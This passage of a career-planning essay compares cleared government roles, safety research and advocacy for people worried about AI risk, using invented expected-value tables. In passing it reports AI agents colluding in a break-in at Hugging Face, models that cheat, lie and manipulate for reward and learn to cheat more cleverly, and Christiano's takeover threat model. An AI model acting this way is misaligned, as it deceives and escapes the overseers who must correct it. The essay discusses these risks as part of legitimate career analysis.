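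| "Congress should pay for tools that let rivals check each other's training runs." | Stays, as an opinion that needs no secret information |
| "METR's report shows how OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face." | Stays, as long as she adds nothing she learned at work |
| "My team saw agents do the same thing in our own tests." | Goes, if the tests were classified |
| "The threshold for calling a model dangerous is too high." | Goes or changes, because the threshold is classified and her complaint hints at where it lies |

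She could rewrite the last sentence to say that officials should explain publicly how they choose which models to test. She can't do much with the third sentence, which is the only one an ordinary commentator could not have written and the main reason an editor would want the piece. The rule also covers leaked information, so she could not confirm the tests even if a newspaper had already reported them.

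If she submitted the draft that day and the NSA took its full 30 working days to review it, she would get it back on 8 October, after companies had signed the White House accord and Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill. An academic with the same opinions could have published without review the next morning.

She could prepare by writing a general article about verification before the next crisis, getting it cleared, and then repeating its arguments in interviews. If she were still at the NSA, she would also need approval from her managers, who could refuse for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

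### What company staff risk

Company staff had far more freedom to give their opinions in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". In the same month, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

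Three weeks later OpenAI had fired both of them, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the break-in. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni understood the company to be accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies.

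OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't check either account, because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared. The three had criticised the company publicly and kept their jobs for a while, which fits OpenAI's account. But researchers whose job is to talk to outside investigators have to share sensitive facts, so an employer can nearly always find something to object to. Similar disputes go back at least to 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time.

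Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC on 21 October that she had resigned over Google's military work and that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, who had also quit over military work, published a similar clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. In November, Google said it had removed the lifetime part for new employees, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

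British law already voids contract terms that stop workers from making protected disclosures, such as reports of a crime or a danger to health and safety. The law protects someone who reports a specific danger better than it protects someone who thinks the company is reckless. One employee suspected that the clause existed mainly to intimidate people. It may have worked, since some staff seem not to have known about the clause until Liguori spoke.

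A company's lifetime ban on criticism is in one respect stricter than an American official's secrecy agreement, which restricts the facts former employees can reveal but lets them criticise their old agency. Officials face harsher penalties, however, and can go to prison for ten years for revealing secret intelligence. A company can fire people, sue them or keep their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity in OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise it, and the company later dropped the terms he had refused.

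Staff at American companies have some legal protection as well. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists or groups like METR, so it would have given Korbak little protection.

All six, from Coxon to Kirsch, signed the July letter, and within three months none of them still worked for the company that employed them when they signed. Two left over military contracts, and OpenAI gives another reason for the three it fired, so it would be wrong to blame the letter. But all six could explain themselves in public within days, and newspapers reported what they said. Someone who left a classified programme for similar reasons could have said that they disagreed with it, and perhaps not much more.

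Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the charity 80,000 Hours, says Claire Zabel thinks that for people already at frontier companies, how they use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. Zabel leads grant-making for short AI timelines at Coefficient Giving, which helps fund the charity.

### Paul Christiano's two years in government

Paul Christiano used to speak at length about AI risk. In 2023 he gave Patel an interview of more than three hours, released as *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, and posted his estimate of a 22% chance that AI would take over. The following year he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a job he held until 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the host says his one frustration with Christiano was that he had published so little in recent years.

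Christiano ended the silence in Toronto between 9 and 11 November 2026 with three public talks, the Hinton Lectures, named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen would have against the US military. He puts the odds at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the odds would be lower with sensible policy, so this figure is not directly comparable with his earlier 22%.

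Christiano's argument starts with training. Companies reward models for high scores, and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not yet see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

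He also expects AI research to speed up soon. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he pointed to October's surge of AI results in mathematics, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's. He asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, and he called for more transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

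Christiano is harder to dismiss because he ran safety for the government's own testing centre. The job probably also taught him a lot about how models fail. But the evidence he relied on most, the break-in and the mathematics, was public, and his standing came mostly from earlier work. As a researcher at OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Hinton credited that method with making the public release of chatbots possible.

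He lost about two years of public argument. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the rules, because he also had a demanding job and has never campaigned much. He lost much less than Clifford Cocks, who had to keep his discovery secret for 24 years.

Christiano may still be holding back. He remains a senior technical adviser at the American centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When he met journalists in October, he did not discuss the decisions of specific governments or companies, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. That left out two subjects he was unusually well placed to know about, the White House's order that the centre stop publishing and OpenAI's firing of the three researchers, who had addressed their letter of protest to the committee he sits on.

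Christiano can therefore tell an audience that AI may take over the world, but he has reasons to avoid naming the officials or executives who are making that more likely. His post at OpenAI may explain this caution as much as his government post does. He also had a reputation before he joined the centre. A tester who joined straight from university in 2024 and left when he did in 2026 would have had the same restrictions but would not have been invited to Toronto.

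## Comparing the cases and testing the hedge

Paul Christiano gave up about two years of public argument and saw from the inside how frontier models fail. The other cases also involved trade-offs, though a security clearance mattered much more in some than in others.

It mattered least in the public campaign of 2026. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September prompted Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. That may give Coxon too much credit, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already spent two months disclosing what their own agents had done. Coxon could publish his reasons without prepublication review.

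| Case | Gain | Loss | Was a clearance necessary? | Futures the gain depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny's career | A think tank, White House posts and RAND; security officials limited China's access to chips | Nine years in one agency; a president later relaxed much of the chip policy | For IARPA and the White House, though much of his reputation came from public work | Close state control or light state involvement |
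| Government testing centres | Early access to unreleased models; developers fixed flaws that testers found | American testers lost the means to publish in 2026 | Only for classified tests | Close state control or light state involvement |
| Secret testing of private models | A filter for nuclear questions in a commercial model | Outsiders cannot check the tests | Yes | Mostly close state control, though the filter came from a voluntary partnership |
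| The Pentagon's contracts | A rule on testing weapons that OpenAI's contract adopted | Anthropic dropped most of its limits under pressure | Probably for the officials involved, though the rule is public | Close state control |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | A lead of two to six years, which the agency did not use | Credit, outside criticism and the idea of digital signatures | Yes, but outsiders soon had the same ideas | A government AGI project, or any future in which agencies use their own research |
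| The 2026 campaign | Company endorsements, and warnings that reached Congress | Some company staff lost their jobs; serving officials mostly stayed out | No, and it gets in the way | Light state involvement or agreed limits |

No gain in the table required a government AGI project. GCHQ's work comes closest to an exception, because the state did the research itself, but its insiders also had the least effect. The nuclear filter is the only case in which making a private model safer plainly required a clearance.

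The table probably undercounts what cleared staff achieve, because a success inside a classified programme could stay secret for decades, as Clifford Cocks's did. Outsiders learned about the nuclear filter because Anthropic wrote about it. Some of the losses are hidden too, since nobody can list the papers that cleared researchers would otherwise have written.

### A worked example with invented numbers

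Suppose someone with technical skills is choosing between a cleared role, safety research at a company or non-profit, and public advocacy for stricter rules. The table below scores, from 0 to 10, how much their work would help in each of the four futures. The scores and probabilities are invented and serve only to show which assumptions decide the result.

| Path | Government AGI project (10%) | Close state control (40%) | Light state involvement (40%) | Agreed limits (10%) | Expected value | Expected value with no project |
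|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared role | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Safety research | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Outside advocacy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The cleared role scores 10 in a government AGI project because few other people inside would be worried about AI risk. It scores 2 under light state involvement, where agencies mostly buy what companies make, and 5 under agreed limits, where intelligence staff could help check that other countries comply. Research scores best when companies make the decisions. It scores only 3 in a government project because many researchers would fail the vetting or never be invited. Advocacy has little effect on a government project that ignores outsiders, but it matters a lot under agreed limits, which need public support to last.

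An option's expected value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the probability of that future. For the cleared role that is (0.1 × 10) + (0.4 × 6) + (0.4 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) = 4.7. Research is higher at 5.0, but the 0.3 gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any single score. For example, a long pause might give researchers the time they lack now, and raising research's score under agreed limits from 3 to 6 would double the gap.

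About half of the cleared role's 4.7 points come from close state control, and only 1.0 comes from the government AGI project. On these numbers, the strongest reason to take a cleared role is that the state may closely supervise private companies, which it already does to some extent.

Without the project, the other three futures share all the probability, so close state control and light state involvement rise to four ninths each and agreed limits to one ninth. The cleared role's score falls to (4 × 6 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 9 = 4.1, while research rises to 5.2 and advocacy to 4.2. Removing the project's 10% chance widens research's lead over the cleared role from 0.3 points to 1.1 and puts the cleared role last.

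If the other three futures keep their proportions, the cleared role scores as well as research once the chance of a government AGI project reaches about 14%. Someone who gives Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast a 20% chance would therefore choose the cleared role on these scores. People who disagree about the career may only disagree about whether a project is 5% or 20% likely, and nobody has good evidence for a number that precise.

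### How much state control it would take

Even with no project in prospect, the cleared role could still match research if close state control were likely enough. If the probability of agreed limits stays at one ninth and that of close state control is *c*, the probability of light state involvement is 8/9 − *c*. The cleared role is then worth 6*c* + 2(8/9 − *c*) + 5/9, and research is worth 5*c* + 6(8/9 − *c*) + 3/9. Both are worth 5.0 when *c* is two thirds. Close state control would then have to be three times as likely as light state involvement, whereas the example started with the two equally likely.

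That is plausible. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He sees signs that two thirds of Congress might support compulsory incident reporting and "kill switches" for AI systems, and he expects the list of popular measures to grow. But Trump opposes binding rules, and 80,000 Hours summarizes Wiblin as arguing that meaningfully slowing the race will probably take another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face break-in.

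Close state control could also take a form that does little for people from the intelligence agencies. Wiblin proposes, among other things, putting government auditors inside the companies. A civilian regulator running that system would want people who can read an evaluation and question an engineer, and it would find many of them at METR or in company safety teams. If the cleared role scored 4 under this kind of control and every other score stayed the same, the role would never catch up with research, however likely close state control became.

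The most doubtful score in the table is probably the 2 for cleared roles under light state involvement. Intelligence and defence officials run even the light regime of late 2026, so knowing their departments may be worth more than a 2. About 3 seems fairer while the Super Intelligence Force makes no rules, and that would raise the role from 4.1 to 4.6. The light-involvement score would have to reach 4.5 for the cleared role to match research without a project.

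This comparison assumes that the person would be equally good at each job. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd lists personal fit, or how good someone would be at a job compared with other people, among the main things to compare. Personal fit can easily outweigh the differences in the table. If no government project comes, someone about 27% more effective in a cleared role than the scores assume would do as well there as in research. A former signals officer who briefs well and has never trained a model could easily be that much more effective, but a machine-learning researcher who dislikes bureaucracy almost certainly couldn't.

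### What a year's wait costs

The scores so far don't include the time it takes to start. If only the next three years matter and a recruit spends one of them waiting, the cleared role loses a third of its value, and its score without a project falls from 4.1 to 2.7. The role would then have to be almost twice as productive per year as the example assumes to match research.

A year is a reasonable estimate of the wait. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, a first Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor now takes 243 days on average. Officials spend 20 of those days starting the case, 97 investigating and 126 deciding. The search for a job comes before those eight months. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) adds that backlogs in polygraph tests, which several intelligence agencies require, can push Top Secret cases to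 a year or longer.

Some sources give lower figures, mostly because the government used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. Some of the records are also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations that found several did not accurately record how long clearances took.

Not everyone waits the full time before starting work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people undergoing vetting start work on a preliminary decision, made after checks of their forms and fingerprints. That estimate covers all kinds of government workers, including many who will never handle classified information, and only about half of agencies supplied data the previous quarter. A new NSA tester who starts this way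 would presumably do unclassified work until the investigation ends. Still, if a recruit lost three months instead of twelve, the cleared role would keep 3.8 of its 4.1 points.

Waiting conflicts with 80,000 Hours' current advice. On 30 November 2026 Rodriguez urged people to make a plan that week to work on AI safety and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks AI could pass a point of no return in the next 12 to 18 months, after which companies might have models that nobody can control or switch off. She also cites Claire Zabel's calculation that if switching careers takes three months, a year leaves nine useful months, so each month of hesitation loses more than 10% of what a person could still do.

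Someone who follows that advice might have an offer from a defence contractor by 1 February 2027, which would be fast. They would start 243 days later, on 2 October. If the point of no return comes a year after Rodriguez's appeal, they will have had two months in the job, or eight if it comes after 18 months. A researcher who needed three months to switch would have started by early March.

Rodriguez recommends joining government offices that work directly on AI, and lists them alongside METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. This suits people who already hold a clearance or can join an office that does not require one. It is hard to combine with a first application to an intelligence agency.

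Other people who take short timelines seriously allow for more time. The essay *Policy career planning in the age of imminent*, from August 2026, gives about a 10% chance that AI could fully automate AI research within a year and calls it likely in around four years. For Todd, what matters is when a person's work would have the most impact, which may include years after AGI arrives, and he thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years. He spoke before the Hugging Face break-in and might choose a shorter period now.

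Over ten years, losing one year to the delay reduces the cleared role's value by only a tenth, to 3.7 points. Research still leads with 5.2 because it was ahead before the delay. A longer horizon could therefore put the cleared role ahead only if it also makes a government AGI project or close state control more likely. It might, since shocks have more time to occur.

Higher productivity can make up for time spent preparing. Todd gives the example of a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive, and says they would make up the lost year in roughly four or five years. The exact figure is five years of work after the training year. If someone has only three years in total, a year of preparation has to make them 50% more productive in the remaining two. Few skills learned while waiting for a background check would do that.

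*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* argues that years don't all count equally, because most of a person's influence may come in a handful of policy windows that nobody can predict. Someone who wasted a year with no window in it would then lose no influence. But if a crisis is equally likely in each of the three years, someone who misses one year still loses a third of their influence on average. If there is only one decisive moment, they have a one in three chance of missing it.

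### One career and a whole field

A hedge is a choice that is most valuable in the futures where one's other choices are least valuable. For one person, a cleared role is a poor hedge. Its scores range from 2 to 10 and those for research from 3 to 6, so someone who wanted a safe choice would pick research. A cleared role is a hedge only as part of a field in which most people do something else.

A field of 1,000 people who all do safety research would produce 3,000 points under the invented scores if a government AGI project comes, and about 5,220 if it doesn't. Moving 50 of them into cleared roles would lower the total by about 56 points (1%) if no project comes. If one does, which is the worse scenario for the field, the move would raise the total by 350 points (12%).

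With a 10% chance of a project, the hedge still has an expected gain of 35 points and an expected loss of 50, for a net loss of 15. That loss would be worth accepting if the first few insiders matter more than the table assumes, and they may well. One cleared person who understands loss of control can tell a project's leaders whom to consult, while leaders without such a person might not know what to ask. The hedge would break even if the 50 people were worth 13 points each in a government project instead of 10.

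One person could spend 5% of a 40-year career, or two years, in a cleared role, but this would help only if the project began during those two years or soon afterwards. The field, by contrast, can keep 50 people in such roles every year by replacing those who leave.

Someone who reasons as a member of the field should ask whether the 50 places are already full. Nobody seems to publish a count of people who took cleared roles because of AI risk, and many of them would have reasons to keep their motives private. Career staff who came for other reasons may fill some of the places, because many respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey were already worried about losing control of AI. If every reader of the same career advice decided independently that cleared roles were neglected, too many would take them. An adviser who talks to hundreds of applicants is better placed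 than any one of them to balance how many go into cleared roles and how many work elsewhere.

### How crowded safety research is

The case for sending some people elsewhere gets stronger as research fills up, because an extra researcher usually adds less when the best projects already have staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the latest broad count, estimates that technical AI safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents, double the 2022 figure. It also finds 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy.

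The true numbers are probably higher now. One commenter on the count thought it missed dozens of organisations, and the technical figure would have passed 700 by the end of 2026 at the count's growth rate of 21% a year. LinkedIn reported in October that demand for AI safety staff had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. However, LinkedIn's category includes policy and product work, and not every advertised job gets filled.

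Moving 50 people out of 600 would cut the research workforce by 8%, though the loss of useful research would be smaller if the field dropped its least promising projects first. Those 50 would put about six cleared people in each of the eight bodies in Horizon's map of AI security work, enough for someone to attend most of the important meetings. The argument for moving them doesn't apply to the next 450, who would add much less because 60 people in each body would mostly duplicate one another's work.

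A field of 600 people is still tiny relative to its goals. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff. The count mixes teams with different definitions of safety work, but nothing in it suggests that researchers have run out of useful work. Research is crowded only compared with cleared roles, which may have almost nobody in them.

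Competition for jobs also matters, because a person's counterfactual value is what they add beyond what the next candidate would have added. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with applicants and employers, mentions 670 applications for a single special projects post and an employer that routinely finds at least 20 apparently qualified candidates per hiring round. Someone only slightly better than the next candidate may add little. But some safety posts stay empty for months because organisations would rather wait than hire the wrong person, and whoever fills one does work that would mostly have gone undone.

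If someone turns down a testing job at an intelligence agency, the person hired instead will probably be competent but have no particular interest in loss of control. A recruit who cares about loss of control therefore adds something only when the job leaves room for judgement, such as choosing what to test. An analyst whose superiors set every question would have little counterfactual value, whatever their motives.

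### Keeping the option open

Some people take a cleared role for a few years mainly so they can return if a government AGI project begins. Their access to secrets ends when they leave the job, but their eligibility, the government's finding that it can trust them, lasts longer. Under the traditional rule, an agency can usually reinstate someone without a full new investigation if they have been away for less than two years. The Performance Accountability Council counts some departed staff as still eligible, and reports that accepting someone whom another office has already vetted takes about two days within the Pentagon. But an unresolved alert from the automated checks that now run continuously on cleared staff can block such a move, and ClearanceJobs reports that contractors get no reliable timetable for resolving it.

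The option to join a project after leaving adds only about 0.3 points. If the invented 10% chance of a project is spread evenly over five years, there is a 4% chance that one starts within two years of leaving, while the option is still open. Being inside the project scores 7 points more than research, and 4% × 7 is about 0.3. This makes up only a quarter of the 1.1 points by which research leads when no project comes.

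Even the figure of 0.3 depends on the assumption that people without clearances could not join the project in time. If a researcher could instead join after the same 243-day wait and then be as useful as a cleared colleague, they would score 7.8 out of 10 over a three-year project, and the expected value of research would rise from 5.0 to 5.5. Aschenbrenner expects the project to be built around company researchers, so a score of 7.8 is at least as plausible as the original 3. The case for entering early would then depend on decisions made in the first eight months, when the project may well set its rules.

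The option also includes returning to research. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who has worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, says several people told her that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. That is one person's experience, but it fits a broader problem: cleared researchers come back with little recent work to show, in a field where methods can go out of date within months. Returning to policy work is easier. Besides the Apollo Research job, the Effective Altruism opportunities board has listed a Senior Director for National Security at $180,000 to $280,000 a year, to lead partnerships with the government on protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states.

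A researcher could also prepare for a government project without giving up other work, by joining the reserve of outside experts that Trump requested in June, taking an advisory post like Christiano's, or getting a clearance through a company's government contract.

A short programme is an even smaller sacrifice. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a Washington intensive course for technical people moving into policy and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Suppose a researcher spends three months out of three years on such a programme, and that it raises their score from 3 to 6 in a government AGI project and from 5 to 6 under close state control. Their expected value rises from 5.0 to 5.2 even after the lost time. If no project comes, they end up almost exactly as well off as without the course. If the programme taught them nothing the agencies valued,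 they would lose about 0.4 points, much less than they would lose from a wasted year.

Larkin warns that most programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many of the coming winter's groups had closed by October. Nearly all the programmes take expressions of interest between rounds, so someone who wants to start in 2027 can at least submit one now.
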